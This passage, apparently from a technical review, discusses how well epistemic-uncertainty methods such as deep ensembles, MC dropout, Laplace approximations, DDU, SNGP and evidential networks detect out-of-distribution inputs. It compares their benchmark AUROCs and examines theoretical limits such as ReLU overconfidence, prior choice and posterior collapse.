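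| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

Mutual information distinguishes the top two rows, which have the same total uncertainty. The bottom row could describe an ordinary cat or an airplane that both classifiers mistake for a cat. Mutual information can therefore miss an unfamiliar input even when it is calculated exactly.

The term "aleatoric" is accurate only if the models are roughly right. On an unfamiliar input, every model may spread its probability over several labels, which raises the average entropy instead of the mutual information. In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) cite three earlier studies in which the aleatoric part detected OOD inputs better than the epistemic part. They also point out that disagreement among $M$ models can add at most $\log M$ to the entropy. For five models the limit is 1.61 nats,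 so inputs that differ greatly in how unfamiliar they are can get similar scores.

### Obtain models that disagree

Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017, are the most direct method. The user trains $M$ copies of the network, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training data, and runs every copy on each new input. Training and prediction each take about $M$ times as much computation as for one network. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used ten-member ensembles in *probly*, a software package and benchmark. These ensembles took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, compared with 3 hours for a single network.

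An ensemble is useful only if its members differ. One variant in the benchmark saves compute by training ten last layers on a single shared feature extractor. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was about 0.50 for both near and far OOD, which is chance. This is probably because fitting a linear layer to fixed features is a convex problem, so training leads to nearly the same solution from any starting point.

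Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, gets multiple models from one trained network. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, and developers normally switch it off afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each pass through the network gives a slightly different prediction. Training takes no more compute than for a single network, but prediction takes many passes. Hofman, Damke and colleagues used 100 per input and set each activation to zero with probability 0.5. The user chooses this probability, so the amount of disagreement between passes depends on that choice as well as on the data.

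The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, and the cheapest version does this only for the last layer. With two classes, that layer needs a single weight vector $w$, and the logit is $w^\top h(x)$. The covariance $\Sigma$ of the Gaussian is the inverse of the curvature of the training loss:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \lambda I + \sum_{n=1}^{N} q_n (1 - q_n)\, h(x_n) h(x_n)^\top$$

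Here $q_n$ is the predicted probability of one of the classes for training input $x_n$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the prior pulls the weights towards zero. The logit of a new input then has variance

$$s^2(x) = h(x)^\top \Sigma\, h(x)$$

The logit variance is large when the input activates features that the training data rarely activated. If the curvature is 100 along one feature and 1 along another, the two weights have variances of 0.01 and 1. An input with features (2, 0) then has a logit variance of 0.04, and an input with features (0, 2) has a logit variance of 4. To compute the mutual information, the user draws random logits with this variance, converts each draw to probabilities and applies the entropy split.

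The last-layer version needs one ordinary training run, one more pass over the training data to compute $\Sigma$, and one pass through the network per new input. Drawing samples takes little compute because the features stay the same. The full $\Sigma$ is harder to store. The last layer of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 × 1,000 weights, so $\Sigma$ would have about 4 trillion entries. In practice, users approximate it, for example with one matrix for the features and one for the classes, which together have about 5.2 million entries. The same covariance can also show how much the outputs for two inputs depend on the same uncertain weights.

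Unlike the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from a class mean, $s^2(x)$ measures distance from the origin. If an unfamiliar input's features shrink towards zero, its variance shrinks too.

### Replace the extra models with a feature density

The density of the training features offers a cheaper signal. If a new input's features lie where the training data had few or none, the data probably did not settle how to label it. Deep deterministic uncertainty, or DDU, fits one Gaussian to the features of each class and computes

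$$q(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c \, \mathcal{N}\big(h(x); \mu_c, \Sigma_c\big)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training inputs in class $c$. Low density counts as high epistemic uncertainty, while the entropy of the softmax output serves as the aleatoric part. The main difference from the Mahalanobis score is that each class has its own covariance matrix. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) accepts that density and softmax entropy can capture the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. But it argues that linking OOD inputs to epistemic uncertainty does not explain what changed in the input or how the change affected the network.

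Feature density fails if the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. This is called feature collapse. In Li and colleagues' three-class network, for example, the features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. Some training methods make collapse more likely. CenterLoss pulls the features of each class towards a single point, and *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that this hurts OOD detection.

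The usual remedy is to constrain how sensitive the features are to the input. Ideally, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$a\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le b\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

with $a > 0$. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops tiny changes from moving the features far. Residual networks make this easier, because each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $\alpha < 1$, the output distance lies between $(1-\alpha)$ and $(1+\alpha)$ times the input distance. Spectral normalization enforces such a limit by scaling down weight matrices that stretch vectors too much.

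In practice this protection is weak. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the guarantee still allows ten blocks to shrink distances by a factor of about 1,000. Hofman, Damke and colleagues let the spectral norm reach 6 for one of their constrained methods, far above the values for which the argument guarantees a lower limit. A network that compresses 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 features must also give some different inputs the same features. Finally, the constraint preserves distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of how much two images differ in content. Shifting a photograph slightly can change many pixels without changing its subject.

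The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines this constraint with an approximate Gaussian process in place of the usual linear last layer. The Gaussian process's uncertainty grows as features move away from the training features. The approximation passes the features through fixed random cosine functions and places a linear layer with uncertain weights on top. The overall size of the cosine outputs stays roughly constant, so uncertainty does not vanish when the original features shrink, as it can with last-layer Laplace. DDU and SNGP each need one training run and one pass through the feature extractor per input.

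### Evidential networks

An evidential network is designed to predict its own epistemic uncertainty. It outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class, and together these define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible label probabilities. The predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c / \sum_j \alpha_j$. Epistemic uncertainty is the vacuity, $K / \sum_j \alpha_j$, where $K$ is the number of classes. It falls as the predicted evidence increases. For a cat-dog classifier, outputs of (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give "cat" a probability of 0.9, but their vacuities are 0.2 and 0.02.

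The training labels do not determine which of these outputs is right, because a training photograph normally has one label and both outputs make the label "cat" equally probable. The loss function may still favour one of them. The squared-error loss that Hofman, Damke and colleagues used contains a term that falls as total evidence rises, and a separate penalty limits evidence for the wrong classes. The vacuity therefore depends partly on the weight of this penalty, which they set to 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet.

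*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) examined such problems of identifiability and convergence, and concluded that the resulting measures of epistemic uncertainty are relative, not absolute. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) found mistakes in the proofs behind some of the main arguments of a pioneering 2022 theoretical critique of evidential networks.

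A relative score would be enough for OOD detection if it ranked unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. But training only on familiar inputs does not require the network to output little evidence for unfamiliar ones, so the ranking has to be tested.

### What the extra computation buys

Hofman, Damke and colleagues compared these methods using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with three runs of each. For ImageNet, the near OOD images came from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far OOD images came from iNaturalist and Textures. The table gives average AUROCs.

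| Method | Networks trained | Network passes per input | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 10 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 100 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace | 1 | 1 if last-layer only | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
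| DDU | 1 | 1 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | 1 | 1 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |

On ImageNet, the ensemble and Laplace both improved far OOD detection by about 0.04 but near OOD detection by less than 0.01. Temperature scaling, which divides one network's logits by a single fitted number and measures no disagreement, scored 0.788 on near OOD detection, slightly better than either. So these results give little reason to use an ensemble if the main concern is detecting new classes that resemble the known ones.

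The ImageNet comparison may understate the benefit of ensembles, however, because all ten members started from the same pretrained weights. On CIFAR-10, where each member started from its own random weights, the ensemble improved near-OOD detection by 0.029. Monte Carlo dropout did not clearly help on ImageNet and made detection worse on CIFAR-10, even with 100 forward passes.

DDU matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10 with about a tenth of the compute but did much worse than a single network on near OOD for ImageNet. One possible reason is that ImageNet has only about 1,280 training images per class, too few to determine a covariance matrix for 2,048 features without further assumptions. CIFAR-10 has several thousand images per class, and the ResNet-18 has only 512 features. Hofman, Damke and colleagues recommend DDU to users who can train only one network, but their results support this much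 better for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet.

SNGP and the evidential network did worse than the single network in all four columns. Posterior networks, a related method that computes evidence from a learned density for each class, scored only 0.547 and 0.564 on ImageNet.

Results from ensembles vary even on the same pair of datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN house numbers as the OOD inputs, a ten-member ensemble in the *probly* benchmark reached an AUROC of 0.948, but Aldomà and colleagues found that the mutual information of a five-member ensemble did not rise systematically on SVHN.

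### Choose how to score the disagreement

Mutual information is one of several ways to score disagreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives a family of measures from loss functions. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the expected loss the user would avoid by learning which model is right instead of relying on the average prediction. The log loss gives mutual information. The Brier loss, a squared error, gives the average squared distance between each model's probabilities and the mean, while the zero-one loss counts only wrong labels.

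| Predictions for (cat, dog) | Log loss | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.368 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0 |

In the bottom row both models choose "cat", so the zero-one measure is zero. This makes it a poor OOD score. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. Mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.860, the Brier measure 0.852 and the zero-one measure 0.762. The measures ranked in the same order with dropout and Laplace, and on two other OOD datasets.

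The Brier measure is often a close substitute for mutual information, especially with few classes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), mutual information and the standard deviation of the predicted probability ranked test samples almost identically, with a Kendall correlation between 0.85 and 0.98 (1 means identical rankings). The choice matters more with the thousand classes of ImageNet. For the *probly* ensemble on NINCO, AUROC was 0.849 with mutual information and 0.787 with the Brier measure.

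The right measure also depends on what the detector must flag. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier prove that the best way to flag likely errors is to rank inputs by expected loss, which corresponds to total uncertainty, not just the epistemic part.

Other scores can sometimes outperform mutual information on the same trained ensemble. The credal wrapper, another method in the *probly* benchmark, records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class. Its score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy of all distributions within those limits. Suppose nine members predict (0.9, 0.1) and one predicts (0.1, 0.9). Mutual information is only 0.146 because nine of the ten members agree, but the credal score is 0.368, the same as if the members had split evenly. With the same ten networks and no further training, replacing mutual information with the credal score raised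 AUROC from 0.783 to 0.800 on near OOD for ImageNet, and from 0.928 to 0.952 on far OOD for CIFAR-10.

### Find which classes the models disagree about

A single score does not show whether the models disagree about two harmless diagnoses or about a harmless one and a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split mutual information by class. They approximate the entropy near the average prediction using its second derivatives. The second derivative of $-p \log p$ is $-1/p$, and there are no terms that mix classes, so

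$$I(Y; \theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \sum_{c=1}^{K} C_c, \qquad C_c = \frac{\text{Var}[p_c]}{2\,\bar p_c}$$

For the models that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each class has an average probability of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so each contributes 0.16. The total of 0.32 is a little below the exact value of 0.368. Dividing by $\bar p_c$ matters for rare classes. If the average probability of a class is 0.01, its variance cannot exceed 0.0099, but $C_c$ can still reach 0.495.

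The sum was slightly better than mutual information at OOD detection. It raised AUROC from 0.724 to 0.735 for a classifier trained on items of clothing, with Japanese characters as the OOD inputs, and from 0.802 to 0.815 for a model that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients, with data on newborns as the OOD inputs. With an ensemble on the hospital data, the difference almost disappeared (0.753 against 0.752).

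The separate contributions of the classes are more useful for diagnosis. On the newborns, the contribution of "survival" was 2.15 times as high as on ordinary patients, while that of "death" was only 1.30 times as high. A detector that used only the contribution of "death", the dangerous class, would have reached just 0.740. The approximation becomes less accurate when a class has a low average probability and a few models give it a much higher one. Toure and Stephens provide a check for this, but they have not tested OOD detection with hundreds of classes.

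### Check the models before blaming the formula

Toure and Stephens found that how they obtained their models mattered at least as much as the formula. In one test, they randomly replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels, which should mainly raise aleatoric uncertainty. When they trained an entire Bayesian network on CIFAR-10, epistemic uncertainty changed by less than 0.05% for each 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty. When they froze a pretrained network and made only the final part Bayesian, it changed by 0.74% to 1.97%.

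Some increase is reasonable, since noisy labels also provide less evidence about which model is right, but that would not explain why freezing the network made such a difference. The experiments did not include the Laplace approximation, but the result is a reason for caution with any method that treats only the last layer as uncertain, even though it may rank OOD inputs well.

Bayesian methods help most when training data are scarce, because many different models then fit the data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) trained networks on at most 5,000 images and drew 500 models from each approximate posterior. With 5,000 MNIST digits, mutual information had an average AUROC of 0.953 over four OOD datasets, compared with 0.794 for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. The Bayesian network was only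 slightly more accurate (97.9% versus 97.0%), so better classification does not explain much of this gap.

On CIFAR-10, the result for mutual information reversed. Its average AUROC was 0.687, far below the 0.905 of an ordinary network's softmax entropy, while the entropy of the averaged Bayesian prediction reached 0.912. Raina and Schmah attribute mutual information's poor result to the prior, which was a single Gaussian per weight for CIFAR-10 and a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians for MNIST. But the CIFAR-10 network also had a different architecture and started from ImageNet weights, so the experiment doesn't establish that the prior was the cause.

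On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit after averaging the logits over all 500 models scored highest, at 0.926, compared with 0.907 for an ordinary network's maximum logit. Averaging logits before applying the softmax keeps their overall level, which mutual information does not reflect. Since all of these scores come from the same 500 passes, a user can compute total entropy and the averaged maximum logit alongside mutual information with almost no extra computation. If mutual information does much worse than the other two on test data, the disagreement between the sampled models probably isn't useful for detection.

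## Find where epistemic uncertainty stays low on unfamiliar inputs

Sampled models can agree on an unfamiliar input because the sampling method approximates the posterior poorly, in which case a better approximation may help. They can also agree because models drawn from the exact posterior would agree there too, and then no approximation will help. Treating the posterior as a distribution over functions instead of weights helps to tell these cases apart.

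### What the prior decides away from the data

Every setting of a network's weights gives a function $f$ from inputs to outputs. A prior over weights, together with the architecture, therefore defines a prior over functions, $p(f)$. Bayes' rule reweights the functions by how well they explain the training labels:

$$p(f \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(f) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p\big(y_n \mid f(x_n)\big)$$

The product depends on $f$ only at the training inputs. If two candidate functions $f$ and $g$ agree at all of them, the product is the same for both, so

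$$\frac{p(f \mid \mathcal{D})}{p(g \mid \mathcal{D})} = \frac{p(f)}{p(g)}$$

Suppose $f$ and $g$ agree on every training photograph of a cat or dog, but $f$ labels an airplane "cat" and $g$ labels it "dog". Both fit the training data equally well, so only the prior determines how uncertain the model is between them.

Gaussian processes make it possible to calculate this effect exactly. A Gaussian process is a prior under which the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. After one observation at $x_1$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the function at $x$ is

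$$v(x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1) + \sigma^2}$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the observation reduces it. The table shows the result for three priors after one observation at $x_1 = 1$ with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. The first prior uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, which makes values similar only at nearby inputs.

| Prior over functions | Variance at 1 | Variance at 2 | Variance at 4 |
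|---|---|---|---|
| Similar values at nearby inputs (RBF) | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Repeats every 3 units | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Straight line through the origin | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

All three rows come from correct Bayesian inference, but only the RBF prior leaves the model uncertain wherever it has no data. Under the periodic prior, the model is as certain at input 4 as at the training input. Under the straight-line prior, one observation removes 99% of the prior variance at every input.

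D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, explain why the RBF kernel suits detection. Its prior variance is the same everywhere, and the training data reduce that variance by an amount that resembles a kernel density estimate of the training inputs. The remaining uncertainty is therefore roughly a constant minus the input density. They expect this correspondence to deteriorate badly as the number of input dimensions grows.

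### Confidence far from the data

Most standard classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that, for almost every input $x$, the softmax probability of one class tends to 1 as $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $t$. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical linear weights within a region.

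The proof uses the fact that the regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate along the ray, and the gap between the fastest-growing logit and any other grows without limit.

Suppose a two-class network's logit gap along a ray is $0.5t$. The larger probability is $1/(1+e^{-0.5t})$, which is 0.62 at $t=1$ and 0.993 at $t=10$. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 only moves the point where the probability reaches 0.993 from $t=10$ to $t=100$.

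The theorem does not directly apply to images because their pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues also ran an experiment. They scaled up the pixel values in images of uniform noise until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence, then moved the values back into the valid range and measured confidence again. The last column shows the result for classifiers also trained to be uncertain on noise images, including the images near each one that they classified most confidently.

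| Training data | Median multiplier needed | Over 95% confident in valid range | Same, with noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Valid images can therefore produce the same failure, although these images are very strange. A multiplier of 8 raises about seven-eighths of the pixel values in uniform noise to the maximum. Noise training hardly changed test error, but it did little to improve detection of near OOD inputs. The CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.856 without it and 0.852 with it. Multiplying pixels also differs from most real shifts. Kang and colleagues found that activations tend to shrink under those shifts.

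The theorem matters most for inputs without natural limits, such as sensor readings and laboratory values. To check a detector, a user can multiply held-out inputs by 2, 10 and 100, or change one measurement at a time, and plot the score. If the score stays within the range seen on familiar inputs, the detector has this problem. Checking each measurement against its range in the training data catches many such inputs with almost no computation.

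#### Several networks do not necessarily help

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to ensembles and other sets of sampled ReLU networks. They proved that as one input feature increases without limit, the maximum softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the average prediction and the mutual information each settle at a fixed value. The proof assumes that, in the region where the input ends up, every logit of every network depends on every input feature. This assumption failed for about 6.3% of the points they plotted in one two-dimensional example. The result covers real-valued features but not categorical ones.

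The fixed value need not be low. Suppose each of five networks becomes certain of one class. If all five choose the same class, mutual information tends to zero. If three choose one class and two choose another, it tends to 0.673 nats, which could easily exceed the scores of familiar inputs. So the theorem shows that the scores stop changing with distance, but not that they settle at a level typical of familiar inputs. This result is weaker than Ulmer and Cinà's conclusion that such methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs.

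Ensembles vary in how differently their networks extrapolate. In Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, an ordinary ensemble produced large areas of constant uncertainty. An anchored ensemble, which pulls each member towards different random weights during training, showed much less of this.

#### A partial Bayesian repair

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian distribution over the weights can cap confidence far from the data. For two classes, let $m(x)$ be the mean logit and $s^2(x)$ its variance under this distribution. A standard approximation gives

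$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{|m(x)|}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2(x)/8}}$$

Far along a ray, the mean grows in proportion to $t$ and the variance in proportion to $t^2$. The numerator and denominator then grow at the same rate, so $z$ approaches a constant. The table continues the example with a mean logit of $0.5t$.

| $t$ | No weight uncertainty | Variance $0.25t^2$ | Variance $0.0025t^2$ | Variance $0.25t^3$ |
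|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.82 | 0.992 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.83 | 1.000 | 0.54 |

With the larger quadratic variance, confidence levels off at 0.83. With the smaller one there is still a limit below 1, but it is so close to 1 that it makes no practical difference. If only the last layer has uncertain weights, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the theorem guarantees that

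$$\lim_{t \to \infty} z(tx) \le \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi \lambda_{min}/8}}$$

where $\lambda_{min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, meaning the variance in the direction that the data and prior determine best. A narrow posterior therefore gives a weak guarantee. The theorem covers only two-class ReLU networks and relies on the approximation above.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested multiclass networks on noise images multiplied by 2,000, using the maximum class probability as the score. Applying a Laplace approximation to only the last layer raised AUROC from 0.109 to 1.000 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.028 to 0.999 for CIFAR-100. For MNIST, the same method reached an AUROC of only 0.096, with an average confidence of 99.9% on the noise. Applying the approximation to all layers reached 0.973 for MNIST, so making only the last layer Bayesian was not enough in that case.

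The gains on real images were much smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.964 on house numbers from SVHN. Kristiadi and colleagues also chose the prior variance using uniform noise as example OOD inputs, which favours the method on scaled noise. A larger prior variance lowers confidence far from the training data, but also on familiar inputs.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same researchers added a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many ReLU features. Its variance grows with the cube of the distance (last column of the table), so confidence eventually falls to chance. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) takes a non-Bayesian approach, adding an extra class designed to dominate the others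 far from the data. Both fixes concern extreme distances and offer no guarantee for an image of a fox given to a cat-dog classifier.

### Exact inference with an unsuitable prior

The failures above could be due to crude approximations to the posterior. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) tested this in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* by using exact inference instead. As the layers of a Bayesian neural network become infinitely wide, under a suitable prior over weights, the network becomes a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function. Exact inference is then possible if the labels are treated as numbers to predict.

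They used a two-dimensional dataset of two Gaussian clusters. With an RBF kernel, uncertainty was low on the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, uncertainty followed the clusters much less closely. They attribute this to the ReLU kernel's prior variance, which differs from input to input, and its covariance, which does not behave like a measure of distance. The argument that links RBF uncertainty to input density therefore does not apply to the ReLU kernel.

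They then tested networks of ordinary width using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample weights from the posterior. Even at moderate widths, the pattern of uncertainty resembled that of the infinitely wide network. When D'Angelo and Henning replaced the ReLU with a cosine activation in their longer study, the uncertainty looked like that of the RBF kernel. This is good evidence that the ReLU network's prior caused the problem, at least in two dimensions.

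Their evidence from images is more limited. They trained infinitely wide ReLU networks to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images per pair. They then compared the most uncertain of the familiar test digits with the least uncertain of the clothing images. The digit had much higher uncertainty, so the two groups' uncertainties overlap, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

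The prior over weights also affects uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. In a one-dimensional example, D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two priors that differed in whether the weight variance shrank with layer width. Both models fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly. Good test accuracy therefore does not show that a prior is suitable for detection.

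#### When a better prior makes detection worse

Choosing the prior that predicts best can even make out-of-distribution detection worse. D'Angelo and Henning generated data from a periodic function and compared an RBF prior with a periodic one. The periodic prior had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029). It also had a higher marginal likelihood (the probability that a prior assigns to the observed data), which Bayesians often use to choose between models. But the periodic prior's uncertainty stayed low well outside the range of the training inputs.

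Whether this is a failure depends on what the detector must flag. If the function is periodic, the confident predictions outside the training range are correct, so an error detector should accept them, but a detector of changed conditions should still flag them. A prior that extrapolates confidently has no benefit for inputs from new classes, because none of the known labels is right.

A user can check a prior by refitting the model with two or three other priors that give similar validation accuracy. If the OOD scores change substantially, the prior determines them more than the data do. D'Angelo and Henning also suggest sampling inputs on which the model has low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data. This can reveal failures that a fixed set of OOD datasets would miss. They demonstrated it only on low-dimensional data, and searching a space of images is much harder.

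### More data can remove the disagreement

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty fails as an OOD signal even in ideal conditions. With unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior over parameters collapses to a single point and all epistemic uncertainty disappears, yet a cat-dog classifier should still flag an image of an airplane. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty and OOD detection are answers to different questions.

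They illustrate this with features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They fitted a last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation to the posterior over its weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary network with fixed weights.

#### When collapse follows

The Laplace formula shows why this happened. Write $C$ for the average contribution of one training input to the curvature of the loss. With $N$ inputs and prior strength $\lambda$, the weight variance along an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $c$ is

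$$\frac{1}{\lambda + Nc}$$

If $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, the variance is 0.091 with 100 training inputs and 0.001 with 10,000. If no training input activates that combination of features, $c = 0$ and the variance stays at 1 however much data the user collects. Li and colleagues' features came from a network trained on a thousand classes, and photographs of airplanes, dogs and trucks probably activate most of them at least slightly. Collapse is therefore nearly inevitable in the type of model they used.

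Uncertainty disappears away from the data if the function's values on familiar inputs determine its values everywhere else. This is true of a straight line. In principle, it is also true of functions drawn from an RBF prior, which are so smooth that their exact values on an interval determine the rest. But with any realistic amount of data, the variance several length scales from the data stays close to its prior level.

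This is not true of rougher functions. For example, a Gaussian process with kernel $\min(x, x')$ describes a continuous random walk. Even if we know the function exactly between 0 and 1, its variance at 3 is still $3 - 1 = 2$. Young's construction, in which no amount of training data reduces the uncertainty at an outside point, is another exception. A ReLU network with uncertain weights in every layer may also be one. If some of its hidden units output zero on all familiar inputs, the data do not constrain their outgoing weights, but an unfamiliar input may activate those units.

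So collapse does not follow for every model class. A weaker version of Li and colleagues' objection still holds, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the prior and will be higher on unfamiliar inputs only if the prior makes it higher there.

#### Smaller uncertainty can still rank inputs

Collapse also need not ruin detection, because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar input have logit variances of 0.01 and 0.04. If a hundred times more data reduces them to 0.0001 and 0.0004, the unfamiliar input still ranks higher. For last-layer Laplace with a fixed $C$ that has an inverse,

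$$N s^2(x) \to h(x)^\top C^{-1} h(x) \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

The right-hand side measures distance in feature space, so with enough data the variance ranks inputs much as a feature-based score would.

Li and colleagues plotted the maximum probability of the averaged prediction instead. As the variance shrinks to zero, this approaches the ordinary network's maximum probability. The comparison therefore shows that averaging over the posterior stops helping, but not that the variance itself ranks inputs worse.

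To test a detector for this problem, a user can train it on 10%, 30% and 100% of the data and compute AUROC on the same OOD examples each time. If AUROC falls while accuracy rises, the extra data are removing useful disagreement. Comparing the logit variance and mutual information with the averaged maximum probability also helps, because only some of these scores may deteriorate.

### What the estimates leave out

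Even when the models disagree, their disagreement measures only part of their possible error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that current estimates ignore errors shared by all the models and miss some of the ways the models could have differed.

They start from the standard decomposition of a model's expected loss:

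$$\text{expected loss} = \text{noise} + \text{bias} + \text{variance}$$

The noise is aleatoric. Bias is the difference between the truth and the average of the models that training could have produced, and variance is how much those models differ from that average. Both are epistemic because they reflect a lack of knowledge about the right model, but only variance appears as disagreement between the models.

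The bias can even appear as aleatoric uncertainty. In regression, a network that predicts both a mean $\hat f(x)$ and a noise variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$ tends to learn

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) \approx \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2$$

Suppose the true value is 1 with a noise variance of 0.01, but every ensemble member predicts 0.5. Each member will estimate a noise variance of about 0.26, and because their predictions are identical, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty will be zero.

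Jiménez and colleagues produced this effect with a function that oscillates rapidly on the left of its input range, where there is almost no noise, and varies slowly on the right, where there is a lot. Regularization made an ensemble's predictions too smooth to follow the true function on the left. The ensemble's estimates there were high for aleatoric uncertainty and low for epistemic uncertainty, when the reverse was true.

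#### Variation that an ensemble never samples

Ensembles also miss part of the variance. Write $D$ for the training dataset and $\gamma$ for the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. Then

$$\text{Var}(\hat y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_\gamma(\hat y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{different training runs}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{different datasets}}$$

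A standard deep ensemble trains every member on the same dataset, so it can estimate only the first term. If the two terms are 0.01 and 0.03, the ensemble captures a quarter of the variance. To measure the shortfall, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. A ten-member ensemble captured only the variation between training runs. All the other methods they tested also underestimated the total variance, including bootstrap ensembles, which train each member on resampled data.

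These experiments concern regression and do not test OOD detection. An estimate that is always a quarter of the right size would still rank inputs correctly. The argument about bias matters more for detection, because networks with the same architecture, training data and regularization can all make the same mistake. For example, every copy of a cat-dog classifier might mistake an airplane's tail fin for an ear.

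Aldomà and colleagues found a further sign that the usual split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty does not isolate unfamiliarity. In their CIFAR-10 ensemble, epistemic uncertainty rose steadily with aleatoric uncertainty. When they raised the share of SVHN images in the test set, epistemic uncertainty at a given level of aleatoric uncertainty fell.

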